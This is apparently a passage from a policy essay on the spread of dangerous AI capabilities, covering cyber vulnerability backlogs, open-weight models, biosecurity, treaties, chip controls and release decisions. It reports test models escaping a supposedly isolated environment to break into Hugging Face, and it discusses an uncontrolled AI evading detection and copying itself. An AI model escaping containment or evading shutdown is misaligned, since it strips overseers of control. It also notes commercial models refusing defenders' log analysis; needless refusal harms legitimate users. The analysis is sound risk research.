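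Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic benefits from impressive figures about its product, but Mozilla's repairs suggest the flaws were real.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those and found that 91 per cent were real flaws and 62 per cent were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked for fewer reports because they needed more time.

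The backlog has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings of all severities on Anthropic's public list on 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the list.

That means less than 0.6 per cent are fixed, but the figure exaggerates the maintainers' failure, because they can't repair flaws they haven't heard about. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in September only about 2,100 of the list's 26,153 findings were shown as reported to maintainers and awaiting further action. The list also misses repairs. VulnCheck, a security company, traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's researchers, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed.

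Some of the reports were also poor. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine. By November the list included about 1,670 findings marked as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. If so, attackers may find them too.

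Repairs went much faster where people were fixing their own code. Businesses using one of Anthropic's public models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By contrast, IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* reports that many open-source products depend on one volunteer or a small group. In the model above, r may be close to 1 for Firefox but is far below one half for much of the software everyone shares.

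Even a finished patch takes time to reach users. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, that could let an attacker take over a machine without logging in. An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw, and Linux's developers published a four-line fix in mid-October. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, were still working on fixes for their own versions. Somebody was already scanning the internet, apparently for machines with this flaw.

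Many companies also run old versions of their software because upgrading might break something. IBM and Red Hat rewrite patches to fit those versions, and they fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries this way, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). Companies outside their programme have to wait for the public fix.

Many software flaws remain to be found. In October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the core of Linux for them. For about $1.2 million, it produced 948 working programs that give an ordinary user full control of a computer. During the ten-day search, other people patched more than 100 further flaws of the same general kind.

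So far this backlog has not led to a known disaster. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws, although it can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. Attackers may also not have needed new flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Ordinary precautions would have stopped many of these attacks.

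A restricted release can also leave defenders without help. In June the American government required licences for any foreigner to use Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

### Whether open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview

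In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. On 41 tasks that required turning a known browser flaw into an attack, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker wants. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the tasks.

Kimi K3 did better at moving through a weakly defended company network. It completed a 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. No model had completed either of AISI's simulated attacks before Mythos Preview did in April, so an open-weight model could occasionally complete such an attack a few months later, but much less reliably. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them.

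Later models, including GLM-5.3, came closer. In November the testing company Vals compared an open-weight DeepSeek model with Daybreak, a model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, on network-hacking tasks. According to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, DeepSeek completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average and Daybreak completed 81 per cent. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for another OpenAI model.

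The company A Security had open-weight and closed models search for flaws it had planted in new web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93 per cent of the flaws per run, more than any of the five closed models. A Security sells security software, and its test included no Anthropic models. Finding planted flaws in a small application is also easier than finding unknown ones in an operating system.

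As of early December, nobody seems to have published a direct, independent comparison between Mythos Preview and the newest open-weight models. The open models have probably reached Mythos Preview's level on some tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that they match it on the hardest ones. If they do, the buffer for this capability lasted less than eight months, and the open-source backlog was still growing when it ended.

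Frontier models have meanwhile become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much better defended network in which the testers had deliberately left no way in. Two OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, always failed. A typical successful run with the newer of the two cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

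The test does not prove that AI can break into any well-defended company. The network had no security staff, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), a configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, if followers again need six or seven months, attackers could have this ability on their own machines by the middle of 2027. Defenders have therefore entered a new buffer before finishing the work of the last one.

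### Why biology is harder to defend

A vaccine cannot be distributed overnight, as a software patch can. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and in December the first country approved a vaccine that had passed a large trial. A year later, roughly half of the world's people had completed a first course. This was extremely fast for medicine. Yet the first approval alone took longer than the current lag between frontier and open-weight models, and the vaccine then had to reach each person, who had to agree to take it.

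Some viruses may never have a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV, for which researchers still have none after decades of work. They conclude that publishing how to make a dangerous virus helps defenders less when there is no vaccine, since vaccines are the main way to protect people.

Defenders can make up for some of this by preparing before they know which virus to expect. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She also suggests screening DNA orders. A few suppliers can do this on everyone's behalf, although orders got through easily in MIT's 2023 test. Most of these measures take years, so defenders have to start long before a model can give an amateur real help.

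Toner thought that the buffer for known diseases had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create them. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no large benefit, so defenders may have had more time than she feared. Attackers also need the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, an obstacle that hardly exists in software. Compared with software, biology therefore has weaker remedies but higher barriers to attack, and better AI assistance could lower those barriers faster than anyone can improve the remedies.

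### Defending against an AI that has escaped control

In the strong version of the argument, defenders face an AI that pursues its own goals, and a single failure may be permanent. Trying to remedy the harm afterwards would then do little good, which leaves avoiding it or defending against it. Toner is much less hopeful about adaptation in this case. People have long experience of dealing with criminals who use new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

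Some people hope that well-behaved AI systems will protect everyone from an uncontrolled one that somebody builds later. The earlier systems could have more computing power, more copies and months to find and fix weaknesses. Toner thinks that advanced models can defend against less advanced ones to some extent in some cases. A reader of her essay added that this requires preparation, because "automation isn't automatic". For example, even if an AI writes a perfect patch in an hour, a hospital still has to install it.

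Much depends on whether the uncontrolled AI can keep trying. Suppose defences stop 99.9 per cent of its attempts to do irreversible damage. If it can make a thousand independent attempts without being shut down, it has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if each failure carries a 10 per cent chance that somebody notices the AI and shuts it down for good, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 1 per cent. Finding the AI and stopping it may therefore matter more than making each defence slightly stronger.

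Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that attacks by current AI models tended to be fairly easy to detect. However, a more capable system might learn to avoid detection, and shutting down one copy would not stop an AI that has placed others on computers around the world.

One of the break-ins during AI tests in 2026 led to a dispute over whether an AI had already escaped control. In July, OpenAI's models left a test environment that the company believed was isolated and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing the models as having "gone rogue". They blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly, because the models were following instructions to look for ways through a computer system. On their account, the incident is evidence of poor containment and provides little evidence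 about AI that deliberately resists control.

The protecting AI could also have the same hidden fault as the system it guards against, and fail in the same way, if developers train both by similar methods. Such a fault would be especially dangerous in the protector, which could be effective only with access to a great many networks and permission to act quickly.

Bergal's case, in which safe AI comes first but is too weak to stop the unsafe systems that follow, is most plausible where attack is easier than defence. A safe AI might detect a new epidemic within hours and still be unable to vaccinate anyone for months. If it can't protect people after a pathogen is released, it could help only by preventing the release or by preventing others from building an AI capable of causing one.

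## Slowing the spread or preparing for it

MIRI has drafted a treaty that would forbid building dangerous AI anywhere. Other people who accept part of the diffusion argument would rather control chips and models, prepare society for the spread, or speed it up.

### Restricting the insights

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all intellectual tasks, until people know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades.

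The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Under these rules, GPT-3 would have needed approval, and DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

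Better methods would undermine these limits. Sixteen H100s running at a third of their top speed need about six years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If methods become three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months. After a little more than four years, the run would take fewer than 10²² operations and would no longer need approval. To keep up, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable, so they propose stopping research into better methods instead.

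Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored facilities. An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. The body could also extend the rules to brain-inspired AI. If Byrnes is right, this matters because limits on large groups of chips would not stop a method that runs on one graphics card.

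Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope to do little damage outside AI and exempt work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. But it is hard to predict which work will stay within its application. Google's researchers presented the Transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so a regulator applying this exemption might well have let it through. The legal position is also uncertain. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The case against *The Progressive* might have settled whether this violates free speech, but the government dropped it.

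Enforcement may be harder still. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and sting operations. But Barnett found that researchers often need no more than eight H100s to develop an innovation, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

He is more hopeful about watching people, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the skill to advance the frontier. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Inspectors could also review the code of large training runs, so a hidden team that found a new method could not use it on a big monitored cluster without revealing it. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that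 this would help, because the benefits of some of the most valuable ideas appear only at large scale.

Both safeguards weaken if AI systems learn to do the research. A secret project would then need chips but no rare experts, and anyone can copy a program. Scher also warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

The most serious objection is that the plan needs almost every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

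### What GPT-2's staged release achieved

OpenAI tried a much milder restriction in 2019. When it announced GPT-2 in February, it withheld the training text, the training code and the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights. It published a version with about a twelfth as many weights, then larger ones in May and August. The full model came out 264 days after the announcement (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

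By then the two students at Brown University had published their free copy, about six months after the announcement. OpenAI achieved that delay partly because Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had said in June that he would publish a copy too, changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others.

OpenAI used the time to study the model with outside researchers. They found that people often thought its text credible and that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text. In November the company reported no strong evidence of misuse. The feared large increase in fake news did not follow the full release either, so the delay may have prevented very little harm. The episode was also not a test of hiding an insight, since OpenAI had described its method from the start.

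### Restricting chips and models

Governments can restrict hardware instead of ideas. In October 2022 the United States began to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a January 2025 rule that went further and also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A new administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. In January 2026 it also loosened the chip controls, and officials now decide case by case whether Chinese buyers may have chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200.

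In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call for much tighter controls because they think AI often favours attackers, especially in biology and against power grids. They would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Each sale would need a licence naming the buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check that chips are at their recorded locations. Chips could also use signal delays to determine which country they are in, and shut down if smuggled abroad.

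They propose securing models well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but not the spies of a superpower. Stopping those spies could take years of extreme effort, and American companies would lose many of their best researchers, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies are Chinese nationals. They also want countries to agree not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

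Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that chips are the right thing to control, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its score on standard tests. This is good evidence that more compute makes better models. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so chip controls can only delay the spread of that ability.

They do even less once somebody publishes a model's weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, but a criminal group could rent that many for about $190 an hour at the price Karpathy paid.

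Export controls on models have a similar gap. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite lawyers who say this was the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Most users got the more widely used model back on 1 July. The order worked because the developer, Anthropic, obeys American law and controls the servers its models run on, but neither condition holds when someone runs a downloaded Chinese model.

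That difference was central to the American dispute over Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. Between those dates, the White House talked of sanctions or a ban over distillation. Yet the government's AI plan of July 2025 had supported open-weight models so that people in the United States and allied countries would build on American technology. The best free models, however, increasingly came from China.

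A ban could reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese developers and make distillation less profitable. It would do little about misuse, because criminals would keep the weights they had downloaded. It could also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, the company's staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. As Commey points out, we can't tell from one incident how often such refusals happen.

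### Preparing society instead

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the technology. They think stopping the spread of AI is the wrong goal, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

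The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues mainly that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on one chokepoint. If a government protects everyone by keeping a model's weights secret, a single leak exposes everyone at once, whereas a mistake by one of a thousand hospitals protecting their own networks exposes mainly that hospital. Resilience also works against attackers who never needed the model. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop a dangerous one whether the customer learned what to order from an AI or from a textbook.

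*AI as Normal Technology* proposes more than such defences. Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the essay lists protection for democratic institutions, the technical and policy skills that defences require, and measures that would be useful however AI develops. It also lists measures that make sense only if AI stays under human control.

They also object to extraordinary interventions on principle. According to a passage that the Canadian writer Stephen Downes quotes, such interventions tend to restrict people over harms that have not happened yet, limit the freedom of those not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. MIRI would answer that nobody can wait for a demonstrated harm if the first one is fatal.

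Toner reaches a similar conclusion about misuse without assuming that AI is an ordinary technology. Because a given ability gets cheaper to develop every year, a government that wanted to contain it permanently would have to police ever smaller developers and ever more computers. She argues that restriction can at most lengthen the adaptation buffer, and that how much this helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Toner and MIRI both start from the fact that better methods erode any limit on compute. MIRI concludes that governments must stop the methods from improving, whereas Toner wants them to prepare for the limit to fail.

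Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience is harder to put into practice than nonproliferation because far more people have to act. A government can regulate five AI companies with one law, but thousands of hospitals, banks and volunteer programmers have to improve their own defences. The repair backlog after Mythos Preview shows how slowly some of them move. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if policymakers don't invest heavily in resilience, they may be forced into nonproliferation anyway.

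Scher and colleagues object that even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have the better tools for a while. They also consider it overwhelmingly likely that advanced AI will lead to at least one catastrophic technology that nobody can defend against. Apart from biological weapons, their examples are speculative, such as advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation. But if even one of them proved real, resilience would fail where it mattered most. Narayanan is much calmer about catastrophic risks, writing in slides with the same title as the essay that "we have work to do but we're on track".

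### Spreading the capability on purpose

Supporters of open weights worry that if AI does not spread, a single company or government could control very capable AI and gain enormous economic and military power. MIRI shares this fear. Scher and colleagues think that between one and ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. They would prevent this by stopping anyone from building one, whereas supporters of open weights would let everyone have the model.

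*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for releasing model weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, researchers can study how a model works inside, and defenders can run it without sending secrets to another company. More countries and groups also get a say in how AI is used and governed. Some of the contributors work for Zhipu, which gives away its GLM models, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

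Withholding a technology can also encourage others to build their own. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems. If governments respond in the same way to losing access to American AI models, restricting access will increase the number of frontier AI developers.

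But open weights spread power less than their supporters sometimes suggest. A university that downloads Kimi K3 can use and alter it but can't train its successor. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI.

The main reply is that open-weight models, once released, have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Licences are weak protection. Meta's terms, for example, prohibited military use of its models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Supporters of release can answer that a lasting monopoly on powerful AI might be just as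 hard to reverse.

Tse and colleagues accept part of this criticism and want lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. But they leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is a large omission because nobody can shut down every downloaded copy of a misbehaving model, whereas a company can shut down one that runs only on its own servers.

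### Whom withholding delays

Commey looks at a narrower decision. A laboratory already has a dual-use model and must choose whether to release it. He considers three groups. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a model or find a foreign substitute. *Opportunistic adversaries* use whatever is easy to get. *Defenders* are spread across many organisations, often with little money. The laboratory has four options:

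- It can keep the model on its own servers and control access.
- It can give selected defenders a head start and then release the weights.
- It can release the weights at once, with safeguards.
- It can release them at once with almost no restrictions.

Commey assumes that under restriction each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, independently of the others. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and a group's chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). An immediate release raises that chance to 1, an increase of e^(−λt).

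In his illustrative example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Release raises the sophisticated adversaries' chance of having the capability after one year by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any other way to get it, so their chance rises by nearly 100 points.

Commey's main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. As he recognises, this follows almost directly from his assumptions, but it corrects the common idea that withholding delays everyone equally. The result doesn't prove that release is better, because release also helps casual attackers and is permanent.

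A head start for defenders works only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which defenders do this, λ now refers to the sophisticated adversaries, and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With the defenders' speed (μ) at 2.5 and the adversaries' speed (λ) at 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. With slower defenders (μ = 0.5) and faster adversaries (λ = 4), it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and even an endless head start would hardly do better.

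Commey then adds the benefits of wider use, the harm from casual misuse, and a one-time loss to reflect that released weights can't be recalled. With his illustrative values, a head start of about 1.7 years ranks narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then release with almost no restrictions.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities, because he chose the ranges of the values himself rather than estimating them from data. When he narrowed or widened the ranges, controlled access was best in between 7.7 and 32.3 per cent of combinations.

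The answer changes if a rival, such as a hostile state, already has an equivalent model. Withholding release then takes nothing away from that rival and may leave defenders worse equipped. In that case, release is better if its yearly benefits, minus the harm from extra misuse, exceed the one-time loss multiplied by the discount rate, which measures how much less people value later benefits. Commey uses a rate of 0.35, so a release that causes a one-time loss of 100 units would need to produce a net gain of more than 35 units a year.

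If a rival has published comparable weights, casual attackers have them too. If λ rose to 4 for every group, a release would raise each group's chance of having the capability after a year by only about 2 percentage points, so withholding would protect very little. But the rival's model has to be comparable at the task in question. Kimi K3, for example, could not replace the best closed models for attacking browsers. A laboratory that releases early because it expects a rival to do so may cause the race it fears, as Shevlane and Dafoe warned about publication.

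Commey's model is much less useful for the strong version of the argument. The user has to supply the size of a catastrophic loss, and if it is large enough, controlled access always wins. A discount rate of 0.35 makes harm ten years from now count for only 3 per cent of the same harm today. That rate may suit an AI model that will soon be obsolete, but it doesn't suit a permanent disaster.

### Which premise each position doubts

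MIRI and the supporters of chip controls agree that dangerous AI will spread if nobody intervenes, but they think this might be prevented. People who hold the other positions expect it to spread but doubt that the result must be a disaster. Few of these positions depend on premise 1, because a finished model can spread regardless of how many insights it took to build.

| Position | Premise it doubts | What would count against it |
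|---|---|---|
| Ban the research | 2: insights need not spread if people stop looking for them | Hidden teams make large advances with a few chips |
| Control chips and weights | 3: the other inputs can stay out of reach of dangerous groups | A dangerous ability runs on an ordinary computer |
| Build resilience | 5: defences can keep pace if enough people prepare | Repairs keep falling behind, or a serious threat has no defence |
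| Release the weights | 4 and 5: many holders can protect one another and may be safer than a few | Someone causes a disaster with a released model that its developer could have switched off |
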